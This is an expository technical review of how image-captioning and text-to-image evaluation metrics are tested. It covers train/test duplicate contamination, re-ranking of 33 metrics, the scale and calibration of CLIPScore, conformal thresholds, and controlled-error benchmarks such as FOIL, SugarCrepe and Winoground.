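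When the lowest ratings are included, people still score higher than the metrics. The four people who rated Nebula captions for Hirano and colleagues reached an average tau of 63.0. The highest figure for any metric on that set is 57.5, which Koyama and colleagues report for Rigel with references. On Flickr8k, *SPICE* reports a correlation of 0.73 between human raters, while Rigel, the audit's best metric on Flickr8k-Expert, reaches 0.60 there. If the two figures are comparable, people's advantage on Flickr8k must lie in detecting the captions that get the lowest rating, because above that rating Rigel's score of 53.3 is no worse than the human reference.

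### Test captions in the training data

Because Nebula extends Polaris, and Spica uses some of the same photographs, Zhang and colleagues checked whether captions in one collection's test set also appeared in another's training set. They counted a sample as duplicated if both the image's pixels and the caption's text were identical.

The Spica training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, and the Nebula training set contains 50.2% of them. The Polaris training set contains 43.3% of the Spica test samples and 24.4% of the Nebula ones. A looser search, which also finds re-saved photographs and captions that differ by a character or two, adds less than one percentage point to each figure. Flickr8k has no duplicates in the training sets, and Composite has at most one in each.

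The ratings were copied along with the captions. The average rating is identical in the Polaris test set and the Spica training set for 96.7% of the captions they share, and in one example the same eight ratings appear in the same order. A metric trained on Spica has therefore been trained on the human ratings for much of the Polaris test. The overlap is only 32% when counted by caption, but it is larger when counted by rating, as tau does, because the shared captions are the ones with several ratings.

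### Does it matter?

A metric retrained without the duplicates may get worse simply because it has less data. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared results on Polaris test samples that the training set had contained with results on test samples whose images it had not. A general loss of quality should lower the results in both groups, while removing memorised samples should lower them only in the first.

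Pearl was trained three times on the full Spica training set and three times without the duplicates, which made up 13.7% of the samples. Its tau on Polaris was 61.3 with the duplicates and 57.6 without them. The difference was 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and 1.2 on the unseen images, so the part specific to duplicates is about 5.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 4.1 to 6.4.

To address the objection about lost data, the researchers ran further training in which they kept the duplicates and removed an equal number of similar samples instead. Pearl then did 7.4 points better on the duplicated samples than without duplicates, but only 0.2 points better on the unseen images.

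The gain also grew during training. The versions of Pearl trained on the duplicates were 2.5 points ahead on those samples after the first epoch, about 7 after the third and 10.4 after the fifth. The last figure compares only two runs, because the others had stopped by then, but the trend is clear without it. On all other Polaris samples, every version stayed within half a point at every epoch.

DENEB barely benefited from duplicates. Its gain specific to them was 0.3 points, with a range that includes zero, and the gap between epochs never reached one point. One reason is that Nebula stores a duplicated caption once, with its average rating, while the Spica training set stores it once for each rating, 6.4 times on average.

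The other reason is the type of model. To show this, the researchers divided the training images into five parts and trained five models, leaving a different part out of each, so that every sample was new to one model and familiar to the other four. With the duplicates from Spica, a ridge regression did 2.1 points better on familiar samples than on new ones, and a three-layer neural network did 8.4 points better. With the duplicates from Nebula, the same network did only 3.2 points better. So we can't tell how much a score is inflated from the share of duplicates in the training set.

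Zhang and colleagues could not retrain Rigel, because only a finished version is public, so they compared it with a judge that had no such training. They found no sign of inflation. This is weak evidence against inflation, since the same comparison showed only about half of the known effect for Pearl.

### Which published results are affected

Zhang and colleagues write that they "do not claim that published results are wrong." The papers on Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel each test their own metric on sets whose overlap with its training data is at most 0.1%, and the audit reproduces most of their figures to within half a point.

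Comparisons between metrics can be distorted when one metric's training data overlaps with another collection's test set. All three later papers compare against Polos on Nebula, although Polos's training data contains about a quarter of the Nebula test set. A retrained Polos scores 1.7 points higher on Nebula with the duplicates than without them, which put the newer metrics at a disadvantage. Hirano and colleagues reported that Pearl led Polos by only 0.4 points on Nebula, and the lead would probably have been larger without the duplicates.

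EXPERT is a more difficult case, because Kim and colleagues trained it on Polaris and Nebula together. They noticed that the two collections share captions and merged the duplicates, and they wrote that they used the test splits "to ensure no overlap with the training data". But each collection's training set overlaps with the other's test set, so EXPERT's training files contain half of the Polaris test samples and a quarter of the Nebula ones.

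BEiTScore used the same two training sets. Nobody has retrained either metric without the duplicates, so the size of any inflation is unknown. *BEiTScore* also reports a 3.5-point lead over EXPERT on Flickr8k-Expert, which has no duplicates, so duplicates don't explain that lead.

### Thirty-three metrics ranked again

Zhang and colleagues then ranked 33 metrics, using versions trained without duplicates where necessary. They include older word-overlap metrics, CLIPScore and its relatives, the learned metrics, and three zero-shot judges (general-purpose models that received instructions but no training on ratings). Two judges are Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the third is InternVL3.5 with 8 billion. All figures below are tau in points over all samples. The ridge regression is the version trained on Polaris with the SigLIP encoder.

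| Test set | Best metric | Best without references | Ridge regression | Best of Polos, DENEB and Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | InternVL judge with references, 60.5 | Qwen 4B judge, 59.0 | 59.5 | Polos, 58.9 |
| Spica | InternVL judge with references, 63.1 | Qwen 8B judge, 61.7 | 61.8 | DENEB, 61.5 |
| Nebula | InternVL judge with references, 55.9 | Qwen 8B judge, 54.5 | 54.7 | Pearl, 54.3 |
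| Flickr8k-Expert | Rigel, 59.9 | Rigel, 59.9 | 58.1 | Pearl, 58.5 |
| Composite | Rigel with references, 66.3 | Qwen 8B judge, 64.8 | 59.4 | Pearl, 62.3 |
| Flickr8k-CF | Rigel with references, 40.4 | Rigel, 40.4 | 39.0 | Pearl, 38.8 |

On the three recent sets, the top three metrics are all judges that read the reference captions. Without the references, they lose between 1 and 2 points on Polaris. Someone who needs a reference-free metric can't use the headline result, though judges are still the best choice on these sets. The only outright first place for a reference-free metric is Rigel's on Flickr8k-Expert.

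The zero-shot judges do less well on Flickr8k-Expert, where they rank in the middle. Several of them are among the leaders when only captions above the lowest rating are compared, so their weakness is in detecting the captions with the lowest rating. Small technical choices also affect the results. InternVL sometimes generates reasoning before its rating, and inserting an empty reasoning block to prevent this raised its tau on Flickr8k-Expert by 2.4 to 3.0 points.

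Rigel is unranked on the recent sets because it was trained on the full Spica training set. With references, it scores 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than the best ranked metric on all three sets.

The ridge regression, which uses references, comes fourth on each recent set, 0.3 to 2.1 points ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl, which also use them. Many of these leads are too small to be significant. Across all six sets, the regression is significantly better in 8 of its 18 comparisons with these metrics and significantly worse in one. It also has a newer encoder than they do, so the result mostly shows how little their more elaborate networks add.

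Pearl shows how much the duplicates can change a ranking. It would have come first on Polaris in 99.8% of the bootstrap draws with its original training set, but it comes twelfth without the duplicates.

The judges' developers don't say which images they used for training, so the models may have an advantage that no one can check: they may have seen the photographs together with the reference captions. The human ratings are much less likely to have been in that data. Zhang and colleagues left out judges based on hosted models such as GPT-4o, partly because companies change or withdraw them, and results then can't be repeated. Kim and colleagues report 58.2 on Polaris, 54.3 on Nebula and 65.9 on Composite for a reference-free GPT-4o judge, close to the figures for the open judges.

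The ranking of the top metrics may already have changed. The large BEiTScore++ model, which uses no references, scores 60.7 on Flickr8k-Expert, 0.8 points above Rigel. A paired test on the same images would show whether this lead is real, but the two figures come from different papers.

### Five rules for comparing metrics

Zhang and colleagues turned their findings into a protocol, and published lists of the duplicated samples so that others can remove them.

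1. Rank a learned metric on a test set only if its training data contains no sample from that set. If the released version doesn't qualify, retrain it without the duplicates. If that is impossible, list its score without a rank.
2. Report tau both over all samples and above the lowest rating. Where captions have several ratings each, also report how often the metric picks the better of two captions for the same image.
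3. Compare metrics in pairs on the same bootstrap draws, correct for the number of comparisons, and name the metrics that can't be told apart from the first.
4. Train a learned metric at least three times, average the results, and explain how the final version of each run was chosen.
5. Show the human reference for the same samples, but don't treat it as an upper limit.

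## Moving from a ranking to an absolute score

All of these tests concern ranking. Someone who wants to remove bad captions from a dataset also has to decide whether to keep a caption that scores 0.7. The score can guide that decision only if 0.7 means much the same for every image and every text, which a rank correlation doesn't test.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Suppose a metric gives four captions the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Squaring them gives 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The order hasn't changed, so neither have Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho or pairwise accuracy, whatever the human ratings were. But the third caption's score has dropped from 0.7 to 0.49. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves these coefficients unchanged, so even a perfect rank correlation is compatible with infinitely many scales. Pearson's r would change after squaring, but not after adding a constant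 or multiplying by a positive one, so it doesn't determine the scale either.

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5, which changes the scale without changing the ranking. Any cosine above 0.4 therefore gives a score above 1, and a CLIPScore of 0.74 is neither a probability nor a share of correct words.

The factor can change rankings when CLIPScore is one part of another score. RefCLIPScore, Hessel and colleagues' reference-based version, is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the candidate's highest cosine with any reference. Cosines between two texts run higher than cosines between a text and an image, and the factor gives the two parts roughly equal weight. Suppose caption A has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and 0.70 with its closest reference, while caption B has 0.26 and 0.95. B scores higher with the factor, 0.77 to 0.72, but A scores higher without it, 0.42 to 0.41.

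### Why CLIP's cosines fill a narrow band

The cosines that Hessel and colleagues observed stopped at about 0.4, although a cosine can go up to 1. The reason lies in CLIP's training, which rewards a true pair for scoring higher than the mismatched pairs, not for scoring high. For each image, the training program turns the cosines into a probability for the true text:

probability = exp(true cosine / t) / sum of exp(cosine / t) over all texts in the batch.

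The temperature t controls how much small differences count. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and settles at 0.01 during training, which makes small differences count a great deal.

If the true text in a batch of 32,768 texts has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and all the others have 0.15, the gap is 0.15. Dividing that by 0.01 gives 15, and exp(15) is about 3.3 million, so the true text gets a probability of 3.3 million / (3.3 million + 32,767), or 99%. If every cosine rises by 0.65, to 0.95 for the true text and 0.80 for the others, the probability is still 99%, because the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor. Once the gap is wide enough, training does little to move the cosines of true pairs closer to 1.

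CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions of their shared space, which is called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two regions, for vectors of length 1. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues explain in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) that the two encoders start out in different regions because their initial settings are random. Training then pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, and these forces can balance before the regions meet.

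Grassucci and colleagues also trained models in which the gap was nearly closed. These models were hardly better at finding the right caption for an image, which depends only on the order of the cosines, but they were clearly better at grouping images and texts by subject, which depends on actual distances. CLIP's cosines can therefore be good for ranking but poor as absolute measurements.

The band's position varies between CLIP models. Hessel and colleagues chose a factor of 2.5 for the small CLIP model they used and warned that larger ones might need a different factor. The band also shifts with the dataset. In *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, Nam, Im and colleagues (2024) computed CLIPScores for five test sets with a larger model trained on different data, and the medians were all around 0.8. A set in which 74% of the texts contain words that don't fit the image had a higher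 median than one in which 50% do. They attribute the higher scores to the first set consisting mainly of generated images. Comparing the average scores of two datasets can therefore give the wrong idea of which has more errors.

### Texts that score high or low whatever the picture

The wording of a text also shifts its score. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared CLIP's scores for texts with a matching and a non-matching image. Scores for three-word texts with the right image overlapped heavily with scores for six-word texts with the wrong one, so no single threshold could separate matches from mismatches in a set that mixed the two lengths.

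Nam and colleagues examined the captions on which CLIPScore disagreed most with their own metric, which checks for individual wrong words. Accurate captions tended to get low CLIPScores when they used mostly common words such as "man", "car" and "woman". Captions with a specific, striking term that fitted the picture, such as "zebra" or "superman", got very high scores, even if another word was plainly wrong ("cookie" for "child"). These are extreme cases, so they don't show how large the effect is on average.

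It is unclear whether rarity itself is the cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that short descriptions of image classes tended to have higher CLIP similarity when they matched fewer captions in a training set. But *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which estimated how much each of 1,000 words contributes to CLIP's score, found no obvious relationship with frequency. Concrete words contributed more than abstract ones, however common they were. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found higher scores for speech with more frequent words and for speech with more concrete words. The evidence for concreteness is therefore more consistent than the evidence for rarity.

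Whatever their cause, these shifts distort some comparisons more than others. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, concrete words raised the scores for both the right and the wrong image. Such a shift cancels out when two generated images are scored against the same prompt, because it affects both. But it can change which of two captions scores higher for the same photograph, because the captions use different words.

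### Pooled and within-image comparisons

Most published correlations pool all the captions in a test set, so they mainly compare captions of different images. The next example uses two invented metrics and two images with two captions each.

| Image | Caption | Human rating | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A | Second | 4 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| B | First | 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
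| B | Second | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The four captions form six pairs, and four of these compare a caption of image A with one of image B. Metric 1 gets those four right, because it scores both captions of A above both captions of B. But it picks the worse caption for each image. Its pooled tau-a is

(4 − 2) / 6 = +0.33.

Metric 2 picks the better caption for both images and gets all four comparisons between images wrong:

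(2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33.

Metric 2 is better for choosing the best caption for each image, despite its negative correlation, but metric 1 is better for removing bad captions from a collection. With a threshold of 0.6, metric 1 keeps both captions of A and removes both captions of B, while metric 2 does the opposite.

Real test sets are far more lopsided than this example. The 5,664 captions in Flickr8k-Expert form about 16 million pairs. In only about 14,600 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, do the two captions describe the same photograph and have different human scores. A metric could order all of those pairs wrongly with hardly any effect on its pooled tau.

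Zhang and colleagues therefore report the agreement on such pairs separately, as order accuracy. They split each caption's ratings at random into two equal halves. The first half determines which caption is better, and the metric gets one point for agreeing, half a point for a tie and nothing for disagreeing. They then score the second half in the same way, to show how well people would do with the same amount of information. They average the results over 20 random splits.

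High order accuracy doesn't justify a threshold, because a threshold needs scores that are comparable across images. Metric 2 would have perfect order accuracy without meeting that requirement. For the same reason, Wiles and colleagues test single-image scoring separately from the choice between two images.

### Images with a known number of errors

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) replaced human ratings with counted errors. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has 165 graphs and about 2,800 images. Each graph has one prompt and between 4 and 76 images, grouped by what is wrong with them. For the prompt "a boy in a green shirt poses with some fruit", the images in the first group have no errors. Images in one of the next groups show no fruit, those in another show a blue shirt, and those in a later group have both errors.

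An image with both missing fruit and a blue shirt is objectively worse than an image with just one of those errors. Which error is worse is a matter of taste, so the benchmark never compares the two single-error groups. It only compares groups when one has all the errors of the other plus at least one more.

The graphs come from three sources. For some, the researchers wrote prompts with deliberate omissions and generated images from them. Others use ordinary photographs, with a prompt written to fit one of them. The rest use errors that image generators made on their own, which makes them the most realistic test.

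Saxon and colleagues use three measures:

- Ordering is the Spearman correlation between the number of errors and the metric's score along each path, with the sign set so that 100 is perfect.
- Separation is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in two neighbouring groups. It is 100 if the scores don't overlap and 0 if the distributions are identical.
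- Distance is the difference between the average scores of neighbouring groups, divided by the standard deviation of all the metric's scores. A distance of 100 means that one extra error lowers the score by one standard deviation.

The table shows some of the results. ALIGNScore works like CLIPScore but uses a different pair of encoders, and VIEScore is a judge. The names after TIFA and DSG are the vision-language models that answered the questions.

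| Metric | Ordering, all graphs | Ordering, generators' own errors | Separation, all graphs | Distance, all graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 62.6 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| TIFA, InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 99.8 |
| TIFA, GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 92.3 |
| DSG, mPLUG | 70.4 | 58.4 | 78.4 | 94.2 |
| DSG, GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 110.2 |
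| VIEScore, LLaVA | 37.8 | 33.2 | 51.8 | 45.9 |

The papers that introduced the question-based metrics all reported that their metrics agreed with people better than CLIPScore did. Saxon and colleagues found only a small advantage when they tested 14 combinations of TIFA or DSG with an answering model. Only four combinations ordered the generators' own errors better than CLIPScore. The best, DSG with GPT-4V, was 3.7 points ahead and needed roughly a million times as much computation.

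Two of the measures treat continuous and discrete scores differently. Ordering favours metrics that produce ties. If four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, the scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get a perfect correlation, while 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get only 0.95. Saxon and colleagues point out that this disadvantages CLIPScore.

Separation has the opposite bias. It ignores direction, so a metric that scores the worse group higher can still get 100. Small groups also inflate it. If each group has one image, any two different scores count as complete separation. With three images in each group, random continuous scores would give an average separation of 57. CLIPScore's lead in separation is therefore weak evidence that it recognises errors. The ordering results are better evidence, and the strongest question-based metrics lead on those.

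### Later comparisons with newer models

CLIPScore has done worse in later comparisons on other test sets, such as the one by Ramos and colleagues on GenAI-Bench, where it was far behind VQAScore. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) correlated a range of metrics with human scores on prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations. CLIPScore was not among the best in any category. Question-based metrics were best in some categories, TIFA for numbers and VQAScore for complex prompts, but ImageReward was best for shape and texture.

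*TIT-Score* compared images made from long prompts by 13 generators, including recent ones such as Qwen-Image and gpt-image-1. CLIPScore's choices between two images for the same prompt were not reliably better than chance. CLIP's limit on text length probably contributed.

These results suggest that CLIPScore's good performance in T2IScoreScore doesn't extend to current generators and demanding prompts. They don't overturn the T2IScoreScore finding, which concerned different images and older answering models. CLIPScore also has no obvious replacement. *JoLT* (2026), which presents a method for generating high-resolution images, measured the agreement among nine metrics of how well an image fits its prompt. The paper concludes that the metrics measure "substantially different constructs", and it bases its main claims on a study with human users instead.

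### Comparing a score with a baseline

The simplest way to make a raw score easier to read is to turn it into a percentile. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this to find which words CLIP associates with faces. For each of the 10,000 most frequent English words, the researchers computed the average cosine with the face images that matched it best. They then placed the word or caption of interest within this distribution. A result of 75% means the word or caption fits the faces better than 75% of the baseline words.

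A percentile removes the effect of the narrow band and makes different CLIP models easier to compare. It needs only a baseline list, not human ratings. But it is still a ranking, so the best of 10,000 wrong descriptions would get almost 100%. Its meaning also changes with the baseline list and the images.

### Anchoring the score to what people can match

Tan and colleagues linked CLIP's cosine to something people can do. They used videos from cameras worn on young children's heads to study how often the children see what adults are talking about. They first tried asking people to rate the match between speech and picture from 1 to 5, but the ratings seemed likely to be noisy because what counted as a match was unclear.

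They switched to a four-choice task. Some people saw an utterance and guessed which of four video frames went with it, while others saw a frame and guessed which of four utterances went with it. The three wrong options were random. The test used 732 pairs of frames and utterances, chosen to cover the whole range of cosines, with about six answers per pair in each version.

A logistic regression then predicted accuracy from the cosine. With the published slope of 18.5 and the midpoint of 0.25, the curve is

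accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−18.5 × (cosine − 0.25))).

This curve gives an accuracy of 28% at a cosine of 0.20, 50% at 0.25 and 72% at 0.30. At cosines under about 0.19, it falls below the 25% expected from guessing, but people's actual accuracy stayed near 25%, so the lower end of the curve is not usable. The midpoint was fairly stable, between 0.24 and 0.26 for each of the eight most common activities.

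Tan and colleagues used this result to support a threshold of about 0.25 for high alignment. By that standard, only about 13% of utterances were highly aligned with what the child was seeing.

At the threshold, a cosine of 0.25, about half of the people pick the right frame or utterance out of four when the other three are random. With more similar alternatives, accuracy would fall and the midpoint would move. Passing the threshold also doesn't show that a text is true. "Should I get you a fork?" had a fairly high cosine with a kitchen scene where no fork was visible.

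CLIP's accuracy on the same task was almost 0% at low cosines and close to 100% at high ones, while people's accuracy rose much more gradually. People could match some pairs with low cosines. There is no reason to expect the same midpoint with a different CLIP model, or with written captions instead of speech, so anyone using either would have to repeat the experiment.

### A threshold with a guarantee

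*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) uses CLIPScore to find wrong words in captions. The program hides some of the words, recomputes the score, and repeats this with different words and with parts of the image hidden. If the score tends to rise when a word is hidden, the word probably doesn't fit the picture. Each word gets an error score between 0 and 1, and the program flags words above a threshold chosen to limit how often a particular kind of mistake happens.

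The user first decides which risk matters and how much of it is acceptable. For example, they might limit the false discovery rate, the share of flagged words that are correct, to 20%. The researchers then measure the risk at each threshold on a calibration set of captions whose errors are known. They add a safety margin because the risk measured on a limited sample may be low by chance.

Gomes and colleagues combine two statistical bounds to get the margin. The simpler of the two, Hoeffding's inequality, shows the idea. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% chance of failure, the margin is

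√(ln(1 / 0.1) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The observed risks in the next table are invented.

| Threshold | Observed risk | Risk with margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27% | 30.4% |
| 0.51 | 18% | 21.4% |
| 0.52 | 15% | 18.4% |
| 0.53 | 11% | 14.4% |

The procedure picks 0.52, the lowest threshold for which the observed risk plus the margin stays within the 20% limit at that threshold and all higher ones. The observed risk at 0.51 is also below 20%, but that could be luck. With 10,000 examples, the margin would shrink to 1.1 points and 0.51 would be acceptable.

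The calibration guarantees, with at least 90% probability, a threshold whose true risk is below 20%. This holds even if CLIPScore is a poor metric, because the calibration then sets a stricter threshold, which finds fewer errors. The guarantee covers the average over many captions and doesn't make any single verdict 80% certain.

In the main test, Gomes and colleagues calibrated the threshold on captions with planted errors and applied it to almost 200,000 other captions of the same kind. For nine limits from 10% to 50%, the false discovery rate was always within 0.3 percentage points of the limit. Gomes and colleagues describe the rates as consistently below the limit, but that is true only of the calibration data. On the test captions, all nine rates were slightly above it. Limiting false alarms also does not prevent missed errors. With the 20% limit, the false discovery rate was 20.2%,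 but the method located the wrong word in only 40% of the faulty captions.

The guarantee assumes that new captions resemble the calibration captions. It still held after a moderate change, when Gomes and colleagues applied the same threshold to captions with a wider range of objects and the false discovery rate was 18.6%. It held less well on a set of prompts for generated images, where they set a 35% limit on the share of correct words that the program flags and observed a rate of 36.8%. They warn that a threshold calibrated on short captions can be too lenient for long ones, and that one calibrated on long captions can be too strict for short ones.

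The choice of which error rate to limit also matters. On the same set of prompts, with a 30% limit on the false positive rate, the program flagged 31% of the correct words. But only 31% of the words it flagged were wrong, because correct words are much more common than wrong ones. A user who expected most flags to be justified would have needed a limit on the false discovery rate.

Gomes and colleagues also put intervals around CLIPScores, adjusted so that wider intervals go with larger errors. They couldn't calibrate the intervals to contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases, because CLIPScore isn't on the same scale as human ratings. The adjustment raised the correlation between width and error in seven of eight comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.44 on Polaris with the smaller model. On Flickr8k-Expert with the larger model, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23. These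 intervals help to pick out captions that a person should check, but they don't show what rating people would give.

### Testing against pass or fail verdicts

*LogicVal* (October 2026) has the most direct test of an absolute score, because each image either satisfies its prompt or doesn't. The prompts describe simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, with conditions such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it." Two of the researchers recorded every object in 3,887 generated images, and a logic program checked the conditions against their records, so nobody had to judge how good an image was overall.

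CLIPScore failed this test. It averaged 0.22 both for images that satisfied their prompts and for images that didn't. Its AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 across the four generators (0.5 is chance). Rescaling or calibrating the score can't fix this, because passing images aren't noticeably more common above any threshold.

A GPT-4o judge and Soft-TIFA had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.92 for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, whose failures were often blatant. For GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.68, because the mistakes were subtle, such as an object on the wrong side of another. A threshold validated on a weak generator may therefore be nearly useless for a strong one.

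LogicVal also has its own metric. A detector lists the objects in an image, a CLIP-based classifier determines their attributes, and the logic program gives a verdict. The metric's AUC was between 0.88 and 0.98. The paper also reports how often its verdicts match the human ones. As a baseline, the last column shows approximately how often a program would match them by always giving the more common verdict. All figures are for prompts with one condition besides the number of objects.

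| Generator | Images that pass | LogicVal agrees with people | Always the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 85% | 90.7% | 85% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 58% | 96.3% | 58% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3% | 97.6% | 97% |
| Qwen-Image | 2% | 96.6% | 98% |

The result for GPT-Image-2 is impressive. For Qwen-Image, a program that rejected everything would agree with people slightly more often than LogicVal does.

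The LogicVal metric needs a formal version of every prompt and a detector that can recognize all the objects involved. It is less reliable when objects hide one another or have deformed shapes, and most of its errors are images that it wrongly accepts. The human verdicts came from only one annotator per image, so they don't show how often a second would have disagreed.

The large differences in pass rates also show why a threshold can lose its meaning when the generator changes. Suppose some metric's threshold accepts 90% of correct images and 20% of incorrect ones, whichever generator made them. For Gemini-3-Pro-Image, where 85% of images are correct, the share of accepted images that are correct is

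0.90 × 0.85 / (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 96%.

For FLUX.1-dev, which gets 3% of images correct, the same calculation gives 12%. With the same metric and threshold, a passing score is strong evidence that the other generator's image is correct but weak evidence that FLUX.1-dev's is.

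## Testing the score on captions with one known error

A controlled-error test changes one thing in a correct caption and checks whether the score falls. For example, if a photograph shows a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, swapping "woman" and "elephant" in the caption makes it wrong, and a good metric should give it a lower score. The test needs no ratings, because whoever makes the change knows which caption is worse. Saxon and colleagues applied the same idea to images by counting errors instead of collecting opinions.

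### Similar agreement with people, different results on errors

In its first training stage, BEiTScore learns to tell correct captions from spoiled ones. To see what this stage adds, the developers also trained a version without it. The table compares the two versions of the large model.

| Test | Measure | Without first stage | With both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k-Expert | Agreement with people (tau, in points) | 57.8 | 60.2 |
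| Nebula | Agreement with people (tau, in points) | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Composite | Agreement with people (tau, in points) | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| nocaps-FOIL (one wrong object) | Average precision | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| SugarCrepe (words added, replaced or swapped) | Accuracy | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| VALSE (counts, relations, actions) | Accuracy | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| Winoground (same words, different order) | Group score | 27.0 | 34.5 |
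| LongCapVLCP (mostly late errors in long captions) | Accuracy | 76.1 | 90.5 |

(The paper prints 88.3 for SugarCrepe without the first stage, but its results for the seven kinds of change average 83.3.)

On Nebula and Composite, skipping the first stage makes almost no difference. The drop on Flickr8k-Expert is larger than the leads some papers present as progress, but each figure seems to come from a single training run, so part of the drop may be chance. *BEiTScore* says the first stage "appears redundant" on the human-judgement sets. Someone with only those sets might have dropped the stage and ended up with a metric that is much worse at catching errors.

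The human-judgement sets probably don't show the difference because few of their captions are right except for one detail. Zhang and colleagues found that a metric can get most of its tau on these sets by detecting obvious mismatches.

Despite its low average precision on nocaps-FOIL, the version without the first stage scored the correct caption above its altered copy 95.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full version. Average precision is a stricter measure because it ranks the captions of all images in one list, and reaches 100 only if every correct caption ranks above every altered one. On this test, the first stage mainly made scores more comparable between images, which matters when filtering a dataset with a single threshold.

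Some of the gain also comes from training on similar errors. The first-stage training data included about 188,000 captions with the same kind of wrong noun as nocaps-FOIL and covered the same categories of error as LongCapVLCP. Winoground is a fairer test in this respect because experts wrote its captions by hand, and the first stage still raised the group score there by 7.5 points.

### What the tests change

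In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) replaced one noun in a caption with a similar one, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". They used only replacement objects that were not among the image's labels, and for each image they kept the incorrect caption to which a captioning model gave the highest probability. Three people judged each of 984 captions, and the majority judgment was correct for 92.9% of them. The later nocaps-FOIL extends the method to more kinds of objects.

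*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) extended the errors beyond nouns to counts, spatial relations and who does what to whom. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) created errors by adding, replacing or swapping objects and their attributes, and by replacing relations.

The next table gives an example of each kind of change and the share of cases in which a metric scored the correct caption higher. Guessing would get 50%. All results come from *BEiTScore*, and VQAScore uses its original 2024 model.

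| Test | Correct caption | Change | CLIPScore, small | VQAScore | BEiTScore, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nocaps-FOIL | Mentions a car | "bus" for "car" | 87.5 | 95.2 | 98.2 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced object | "Two adult bears play fight in the water" | "A flock of ducks" for the bears | 93.6 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| SugarCrepe, added object | "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish" | Adds a robot toy | 87.3 | 95.4 | 86.9 |
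| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" | Woman and elephant change places | 61.2 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| VALSE, counting | "There are four zebras" | "six" for "four" | 64.2 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| VALSE, relations | "A cat plays with a pocket knife on a table" | "underneath" for "on" | 60.6 | 82.2 | 86.7 |
| VALSE, roles | "A man shouts at a woman" | Man and woman change places | 59.8 | 82.3 | 93.9 |

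CLIPScore does well when the error adds a new object, but it is only slightly better than guessing when the same words are rearranged. CLIP's training probably explains this bag-of-words behaviour. A training batch rarely contains two texts with the same words in a different order, so the text encoder could succeed by recognizing which things a text mentions.

A high score on a controlled-error test is meaningful only if the metric can't achieve it without the image. Hsieh and colleagues found that many earlier tests failed this requirement. The wrong captions in those tests included "The grass is eating the horse", which anyone can reject without seeing the picture. On nine of ten test tasks, programs that rated only the plausibility or grammar of the text beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

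For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and plausible, and removed by hand any that accurately described the image. They then balanced the set so that the wrong caption looked more plausible than the correct one as often as it looked less plausible.

LongCapVLCP may have brought back some of the old problem. For role swaps, its developers told GPT-4o to write a "wrong and incoherent" caption and gave "The table is on the apple" as an example. When GPT-4o later judged the test captions, it got 95.0% of the role swaps right but only 64.6% of the changed counts.

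### The same words in a different order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A metric scores all four combinations of image and caption, and there are three ways to mark the result:

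- The text score counts an example as correct if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other one.
- The image score counts it as correct if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other one.
- The group score requires both.

The group score requires both true pairs to score above both false pairs. Four random scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those meet this condition, so chance performance is 4/24, or 16.7%.

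| Metric | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| VQAScore, Qwen3.5-27B | 83.2 | 82.8 | 75.5 |
| VQAScore, original model | 60.8 | 55.3 | 44.8 |
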